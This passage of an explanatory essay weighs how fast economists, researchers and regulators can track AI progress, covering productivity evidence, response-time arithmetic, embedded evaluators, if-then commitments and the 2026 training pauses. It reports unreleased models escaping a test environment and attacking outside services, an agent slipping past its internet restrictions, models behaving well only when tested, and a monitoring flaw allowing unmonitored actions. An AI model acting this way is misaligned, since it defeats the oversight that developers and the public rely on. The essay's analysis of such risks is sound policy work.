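If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. With an unlimited amount of code, it would rise by 26%. If X were 2.8 and people also became 10% more productive at reviewing and releasing, output would be 36% higher than at the start. Once code is plentiful, even a small improvement at the human stages therefore adds far more output than better code-writing models do. The same formula implies that output would jump if AI learned to do the human stages well. The equal weights are only for illustration, and software has several such stages.

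### Productivity and jobs so far

If gains shrink this much in programming, it isn't surprising that most executives see no effect on their whole firm. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% reported no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37% of firms reported an effect on operating profit, the same as a year earlier, although many more large firms were scaling up their use of AI agents.

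The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. That reduction would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Employees in the United States, however, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know their own plans better than employees do, but neither group can predict how many jobs new firms will create.

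Economists' longer forecasts differ much more. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American productivity, measured across all inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimate that labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over a decade. Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects by the cost savings in those tasks. For example, a 15% saving in tasks that make up 5% of all costs raises productivity by 0.75%. Both figures depend on what models can do, so such a forecast goes out of date as quickly as the model tests it relies on.

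The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of workers aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%, though they found no widespread displacement. A relative fall of 16% doesn't necessarily mean that 16% of the jobs disappeared, because it would also appear if employment stayed flat in the exposed occupations and grew by nearly a fifth in the others.

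Brynjolfsson's team allowed for events that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. But a firm that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic might have cut back on them for reasons unrelated to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024. That is good evidence against large early effects on ordinary workers. However, it predates capable agents, and an average over whole workplaces could hide a fall among a small group.

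Freelance work changed sooner. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT reduced the demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and increased the demand for machine learning programming by 24%. A client who stops hiring a freelance translator doesn't have to reorganise a department or dismiss anyone, so the change takes fewer steps. Together, these results suggest that AI has reduced employment in some narrow groups while its effect on total employment is still too small to see.

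### The electric factory

In the 1980s, economists wondered why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered by comparing computers with the electric generator. By 1899, about twenty years after the first practical light bulb, electric lighting had reached about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares passed half around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade.

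Griffith's account of factories that replaced a steam engine with one large motor explains part of this delay. David adds that the design of factory buildings also contributed. When overhead shafts and belts powered every machine, a factory needed a strong frame and several compact floors. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could design light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a fault no longer stopped a whole row. But a factory with shafts could remain profitable for decades, so it made little sense to demolish it before it wore out.

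In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Gavin Wright trace the rise in American productivity after the First World War partly to this new kind of factory, which used less capital and less labour. They compare the United States with Britain to show what was particular to the American case.

Steam power took even longer to show its effects. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise national productivity much.

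AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm can subscribe to it without putting up a new building. Procedures, training and liability are more likely to slow adoption, and firms can change those sooner than they can replace a factory. Electricity's 40-year delay is therefore not enough reason to expect the same delay for AI. Electricity's history is still a reason to expect the largest gains in firms that redesign their work, so those firms are the first place to look for them.

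### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer a different account of the delay, in which measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, falling before it rises. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train staff, write procedures and build software. This work creates something valuable, but statisticians mostly count it as a cost and not as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment pays off.

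Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit a year. For two years, five of them reorganise the work instead of producing. They then return to production, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 10%.

| Year | Employees in production | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

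The last column values the reorganisation at what those employees would otherwise have made. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then jumps, although the firm never became less productive. The measured gain in year 3 also overstates the real one. The firm invested 10 units of labour in the new methods. If it needs to earn 30% a year on that investment to cover interest and wear, 3 of the 10 extra units go towards that return, and the real gain is 7.

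National figures can hide this for longer, because firms don't all start at once. If a tenth of all firms begin the same process each year, average output is 0.5% lower in the first year and 1% lower in the second. In the third year it is back where it started, because the first group's gains cancel out the losses of the next two. An economist who looked only at that year's average would conclude that the technology had done nothing. By the fifth year, average output is 2% higher than at the start.

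Rapid progress could also prolong the dip. If the firm reorganised again for every new model, 5% of its staff would never return to production, and measured output would settle at 95% of 110, or 104.5. Managers who expect a much better model next year may reasonably wait before redesigning anything.

The surveys don't fit the J-curve well as an explanation of why AI's effects are hard to see today. An executive would notice a 5% drop in sales per employee, and nearly nine in ten reported no change. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow", consisting mostly of subscriptions. The typical firm had invested little in additional capital. They also found a gap between productivity gains and measured results, which they think reflects delayed revenue. But most firms have probably not begun the expensive reorganisation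 that causes the J-curve's dip. If so, the J-curve is more useful as a forecast of what may happen when they do, and a small fall in measured productivity at that point would not show that AI had failed.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the general conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor draw from these delays: a long causal chain connects better models with effects on society, and both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They therefore argue that governments should worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on deployment. They expect AI's effects to be as profound as electricity's, but to take decades.

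On this view, the limits on AI's adoption lie outside the technology, so neither disappointing models nor breakthroughs are evidence for or against their thesis. American air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. They also found that among about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Safety is a major reason for this. One tool for predicting sepsis tested well but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

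The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. (The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automating AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years.) Hospitals may have no good AI tool for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their employer. A language model needs no installation, and people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

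Both sides cite surveys of doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor use one by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% in the other side's survey, and the difference probably comes from who answered and what counted as a clinical decision. The higher figure shows that employees can bring AI into a cautious institution long before the institution approves it, though not that doctors let AI decide. Formal adoption figures don't count this unapproved use.

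For ordinary firms, the evidence since then mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Individuals took up AI quickly, as the AI Futures Project predicted, but the share of firms reporting higher profits barely changed over a year in which models got much better. The AI Futures Project's stronger reply is that its thesis doesn't depend on ordinary firms. It says adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models and have the most skilled users.

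If AI research speeds up enough inside those companies, the resulting systems might get around some of the outside limits, for example by designing better experiments or helping officials approve things faster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove limits that lie elsewhere. That is true of some limits, such as the length of a five-year drug trial, which is the same whoever designs it. Others are less fixed than they look. Narayanan's main example is how long self-driving cars took to learn, but the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI that learned from less data would depend less on slow real-world experience.

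*Lab vs. Life* describes the disagreement as being about where progress happens, in a research lab or in the exchange between research and everyday use. So far it has happened in both, depending on whether a computer can check the work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is correct, because slow and accelerating changes look much alike in their early stages. Thompson praises the original essay highly but also asks what follows if it is wrong, and identifies recursive self-improvement as the main way it could be.

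Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in this way. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to that. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This makes their claim harder to defend, though a doubling is far from an uncontrolled acceleration.

### Uses that need no wide adoption

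AI companies can skip most of the steps that delay adoption elsewhere. They don't have to wait for a product or sign a contract, and their staff can use a model before its release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, then began handing whole files to agents. Anthropic says its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

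That is fast, but it isn't unique to AI companies. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in a similar period. The two companies differ more in what the code is for: faster coding may eventually give the software firm's customers a better product, while at Anthropic it may produce a better model, which then helps build the next one. The gains also shrink between coding and research at Anthropic, where AI wrote four-fifths of the code but research sped up only about twofold. Even a modest gain matters, though, if it feeds into the next model, and that can happen without any outside firm adopting AI.

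Misuse doesn't require wide adoption by firms either. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attack hospital computers, and the model is good enough for the attack to work. With 800 million users, that is 800 attackers, and the danger is the same whether 18% or 69% of firms use AI. A survey of firms would not detect this danger. For this kind of risk, the relevant delay is the time between a model becoming capable of the attack and someone trying it, which could be days.

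Attackers face bottlenecks too. A criminal who breaks into a company's network still has to collect the ransom without getting caught, and someone who learns from a model how to grow a dangerous virus still needs materials and laboratory skill. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such limits, along with better defences, when they recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting models. Their advice is sensible, but defence depends on wide adoption. If AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, a single attacker can exploit it, and every organisation has to install the repair to be protected. If 90% do so within a month, 1,000 are still exposed. Slow adoption delays AI's use in protecting hospitals, small firms and local governments, as well as its benefits to the economy.

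## Whether tracking can keep up, and whether trying is futile

The delays in testing, research, law and adoption could lead someone to conclude that tracking AI progress is futile. If every test, study or rule is obsolete by the time it is ready, none of them can change what happens.

Amin and colleagues come close to this view in their review of 130 studies. They write that by the time anyone formally identifies a fault in a model, developers have moved on by several generations, and they call governance based on past failures "obsolete". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

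Neither concludes that people should give up. Amin and colleagues want strict pre-release checks that commercial pressure can't override, and Amodei proposes new laws. Other writers on the pacing problem favour soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that courts don't enforce, because people can revise these faster than a statute. They share the narrower claim that rules written after the event, through ordinary legislation, come too late.

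Image generators support the pessimists' view. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a FAR.AI conference report, summarises a talk by Stephen Casper of MIT that describes the case. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with careful safeguards. Four months later another developer released Stable Diffusion openly, without content filters, and within two days it was the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent. OpenAI's safeguards did nothing to prevent this. The EU's ban on supplying systems for making such images applies from December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

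That ban came too late for many victims, but it can still protect others because the harm continues. A rule can be useful even if the model that prompted it is long out of date, as long as it comes before the harm it could prevent.

### How fast a response has to be

A response has three stages. Someone detects a warning sign, someone with authority decides what to do, and people carry out the decision. If these stages take D, C and I months, and the harm follows the first warning by W months, the response is in time when

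D + C + I < W.

Suppose a model can carry out part of a serious cyberattack, and models will be able to carry out a whole one 12 months later. Testers need two months to notice and confirm this warning sign, officials need six to agree on a rule, and companies need 12 to comply. The response takes 20 months, so it comes eight months late.

Now suppose officials and companies have agreed in advance what will happen if a model passes a certain test. Detection still takes two months, but confirming the result takes only two weeks, and the companies need one month to switch on safeguards they have already built. The total is 3.5 months, and all the time saved comes from deciding and building before the warning.

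The warning time depends on how fast AI improves. If the warning appears when the time horizon is h₁ and the harm becomes possible at h₂, then with a doubling time of T months,

W = T × log₂(h₂ / h₁).

With a four-month doubling time, there are three doublings in twelve months, for example from one hour to eight. The table shows how the two responses perform at other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Warning time | 20-month response | 3.5-month response |
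|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 1 month to spare | 17.5 months to spare |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months late | 8.5 months to spare |
| 2 months | 6 months | 14 months late | 2.5 months to spare |
| 1 month | 3 months | 17 months late | half a month late |

An earlier warning sign would also help. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it would double five times during the 20-month response. So if the danger began at eight-hour tasks, testers would have to react when models could do 15-minute tasks. A sign that early would produce many false alarms.

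In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents (ones pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a new law that takes as long as California's did would at best arrive just in time. But this is one executive's forecast, so a legislature can't use it to set a deadline with much confidence.

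Some crises come with too little warning for officials to meet before acting. US Congressman Bill Foster told the FAR.AI conference that AI agents could compress bank runs from days to minutes. Only an automatic measure, such as a preset limit on withdrawals, could work at that speed. Foster also said that AI policy in the House of Representatives currently goes through seven committees.

### When a fast response still fails

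If the harm is the first sign of the problem, W is zero and no procedure is fast enough. Models that detect tests and behave well during them make this more likely. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The damage was limited, so the attack could serve as a warning of something worse.

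The people who set a trigger may also choose the wrong measure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N pieces (words or parts of words) and the model gave probability pᵢ to each piece that actually came next, then

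perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can calculate it with little compute, and it doesn't saturate the way exam scores do.

But Pachocki accepts that figures from different companies are hard to compare. One likely reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, whose natural logarithm is −60. If one model divides the passage into 20 pieces and the other into 25, the first has a perplexity of e³, or about 20, and the second has a perplexity of e^2.4, or about 11, although it predicted the passage no better.

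Companies could solve that problem by counting characters and agreeing on a text. It is harder to fix the fact that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers without crossing a perplexity threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also reports that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because the figures come from its internal code.

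Even with a good warning and a good trigger, someone has to be willing to act. People are least willing when acting is expensive, as it usually is for a company with a valuable new model.

### Faster and clearer research

Posting a preprint removes the wait for peer review but not the delay before a paper is written. In the PLOS One comparison of students with GPT-4o, a preprint posted on the day of submission would have saved only four of the 23 months. Readers of preprints also have to judge quality themselves.

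A living review, which its authors update on a schedule, has a similar limit. If they update it every three months and need a month to search and write, the review adds one to four months of delay. But if the trials it collects tested models that were 21 months old, readers still learn about models roughly two years old.

Trials that let researchers replace the model address this problem more directly, but they mix results from different models. One solution is to use the old and new models side by side for a while and randomly assign patients to them. If each model gets half the patients, the margin of error on its average result grows by about 40%. Researchers would need twice as many patients using AI to restore the original precision.

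Exact reporting lets readers see how old a study's evidence is, though it doesn't make the study faster. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers the model's version and how the researchers set it up. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and they want funders to require it as a condition of grants and to pay for access to newer models. Their online tool, FrontierLag, audits a paper when a reader enters its identifier.

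The checklist is probably the easiest remedy, but it relies on authors knowing which model they used. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford told the FAR.AI conference that users have no reliable way to check this. A company may send requests to different versions, use a compressed model at busy times or update the model without notice. An honest author could therefore complete the checklist incorrectly. Bucknall suggested solutions ranging from disclosure by companies to hardware that produces cryptographic proof of which model ran.

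### Finding problems sooner

Computers can run tests much faster than people, so automation should help detect problems sooner. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend replacing occasional audits with continuous monitoring, including automated attacks on a company's own systems and alerts when a model behaves unusually. They say organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays in deployment, but they don't cite a study that shows this. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, and the article promotes that company's monitoring product.

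Automation helps much less with deciding what to test. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although newer models came closer. People therefore still have to think of the dangers to test for, and automatically running a test many times won't reveal a danger it doesn't check for.

Monitoring systems can also have flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

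That visit is good evidence for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. Two people found serious faults in three weeks, and OpenAI could start fixing them immediately. The public waited another ten weeks and received only a broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Companies worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, so some restrictions are likely to remain.

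OpenAI began a larger programme in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

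OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

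In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Staff conversations matter because an evaluator can't ask for a document without knowing it exists. Still, Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell how much its findings cover.

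Embedded evaluators shorten detection, but in these pilots they can't stop a training run or block a release. Someone else has to decide.

### Deciding in advance

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specific step if a model reaches a specific capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that outside experts can't get around. Such commitments reduce the decision time in the inequality, because people argue about the response before they need it.

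*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains why the early commitments were vague and poorly justified. The research that could support precise commitments might take decades, so companies published a first version and planned to improve it, as they would with software. Karnofsky suggests that critics should pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

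But companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Several companies are close together at the frontier, so that exception could apply when a pause is most needed.

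Anthropic's change is strong evidence that one company's if-then commitment is unreliable when its rivals haven't made the same one, though it doesn't make such commitments worthless. A company that pauses alone falls behind, and if the others continue, the danger may be much the same. A shared or legally binding trigger would reduce this problem. OpenAI now argues for shared standards that would require companies to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, though it leaves open who would enforce them.

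Legislators can also save time by putting general duties in a law and letting experts write the details. The EU did this in two ways for its AI Act, and one was much faster. Ze Shen Chin told the FAR.AI conference that the committee writing the Act's formal standards started in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. For general-purpose models, a separate group with expert chairs began a Code of Practice in September 2024. The code was officially confirmed on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties applied.

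Chin attributes the difference to formal standards bodies giving up speed to reach consensus. The comparison is slightly unfair to the standards, because they have to work for many kinds of product, while the code covers a few developers of large models and is voluntary. Still, 11 months is fast enough to be useful, and the difference suggests that the choice of who writes the details matters as much as the decision to delegate them.

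Legislators can also write a law to expire unless they renew it. If the Delaney Clause had lasted only ten years at a time, Congress would have had to reconsider that ban on food additives in 1968. But a useful rule may lapse because a legislature is busy or divided, and companies may delay complying in the hope that it will. Expiry suits technical details, such as a training-compute threshold, better than basic protections, such as the ban on discrimination.

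### Slowing the technology

Faster institutions would need less time to track AI, and slower AI progress would give them more time to do it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", which called for US government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not set a date for doing so.

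IFP, an American think tank, points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. In its own review, IFP finds evidence that companies are increasingly automating AI research, but says the effect on capability and the resulting risks are less well understood. It proposes an if-then rule for pacing. Officials would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing AI. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

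In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states, including China. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

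Suppose critical capabilities are six doublings away. At a four-month doubling time, models will reach them in two years. To gain one more year, the doubling time has to rise to six months.

Amodei suggested one way to do that in a second essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each generation of models takes five months and the wait adds two and a half, the doubling time rises by half, from four months to six. This is an upper estimate, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait, which on the same assumptions would delay the critical level by only about two months.

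Amodei's outline also includes risk assessments before training, mandatory safety thresholds, and government power to block models that fail independent tests. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. If Amodei is wrong, extra time helps only if researchers use it to find a method that works.

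Institutions would still need to move faster if AI progress slowed. With a six-month doubling time, the three doublings in the cyberattack example would take 18 months, so the 20-month response would still be late.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies have already paused several times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the company called "a real competitive cost". The September pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

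Anthropic has delayed the main training stage of its next model from November to January. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the delay.

These pauses show that a company can stop training soon after a warning, which undermines the claim that nobody can slow a commercially valuable technology. But the pauses have been short. At a four-month doubling time, a six-week delay leaves the time horizon about 23% shorter than it would otherwise have been, for example 10 hours instead of 13.

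Companies also kept releasing new models. Mowshowitz's weekly AI news round-up, *AI #195*, mentions the November releases of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. The companies may have trained these models before the pauses, so the releases don't prove the pauses had no effect. At the start of December it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Rivals have little reason to rely on a pause if they can't tell whether it is in force.

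### Competition, lost benefits and verification

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, copy proven methods and avoid the cost of failed experiments. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

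The United States would lose more of its lead under limits on computing power or automated research, though according to ChinaTalk it would probably keep some. Even if Chinese companies lost no time, a six-week American delay would reduce a lead of six or seven months to about five. The objection is therefore weak against short delays but much stronger against a year-long pause.

Political leaders have mostly rejected the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's September proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other country speeds up to overtake it. This ends when the trailing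 country comes to believe a catastrophe would do more harm, not when it loses chips. If the model is right, sharing information about accidents with China may do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, though a model with two players leaves out a lot.

Slower progress would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make things worse, for example by increasing inequality, if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. IFP's proposal partly addresses their concern, since it would apply only after a company crossed a threshold and would move resources towards spreading existing AI.

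Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests continuing development at full speed and slowing only the release of new models, as regulators do with medicines. This would give testers more time, but it wouldn't have prevented the July attacks, which came from unreleased models. It could also widen the gap between what AI companies can use themselves and what everyone else can buy, which IFP lists as a risk.

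Verification is the hardest problem for an international agreement on AI. The New Indian Express compares an AI agreement with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they couldn't. Later arms agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

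Embedded evaluators could check companies that admit them, but a rival government is unlikely to admit them. IFP therefore recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on ways to monitor computing power. Until such tools exist, governments can agree on narrower measures that don't require counting computations, such as reporting serious accidents to each other.
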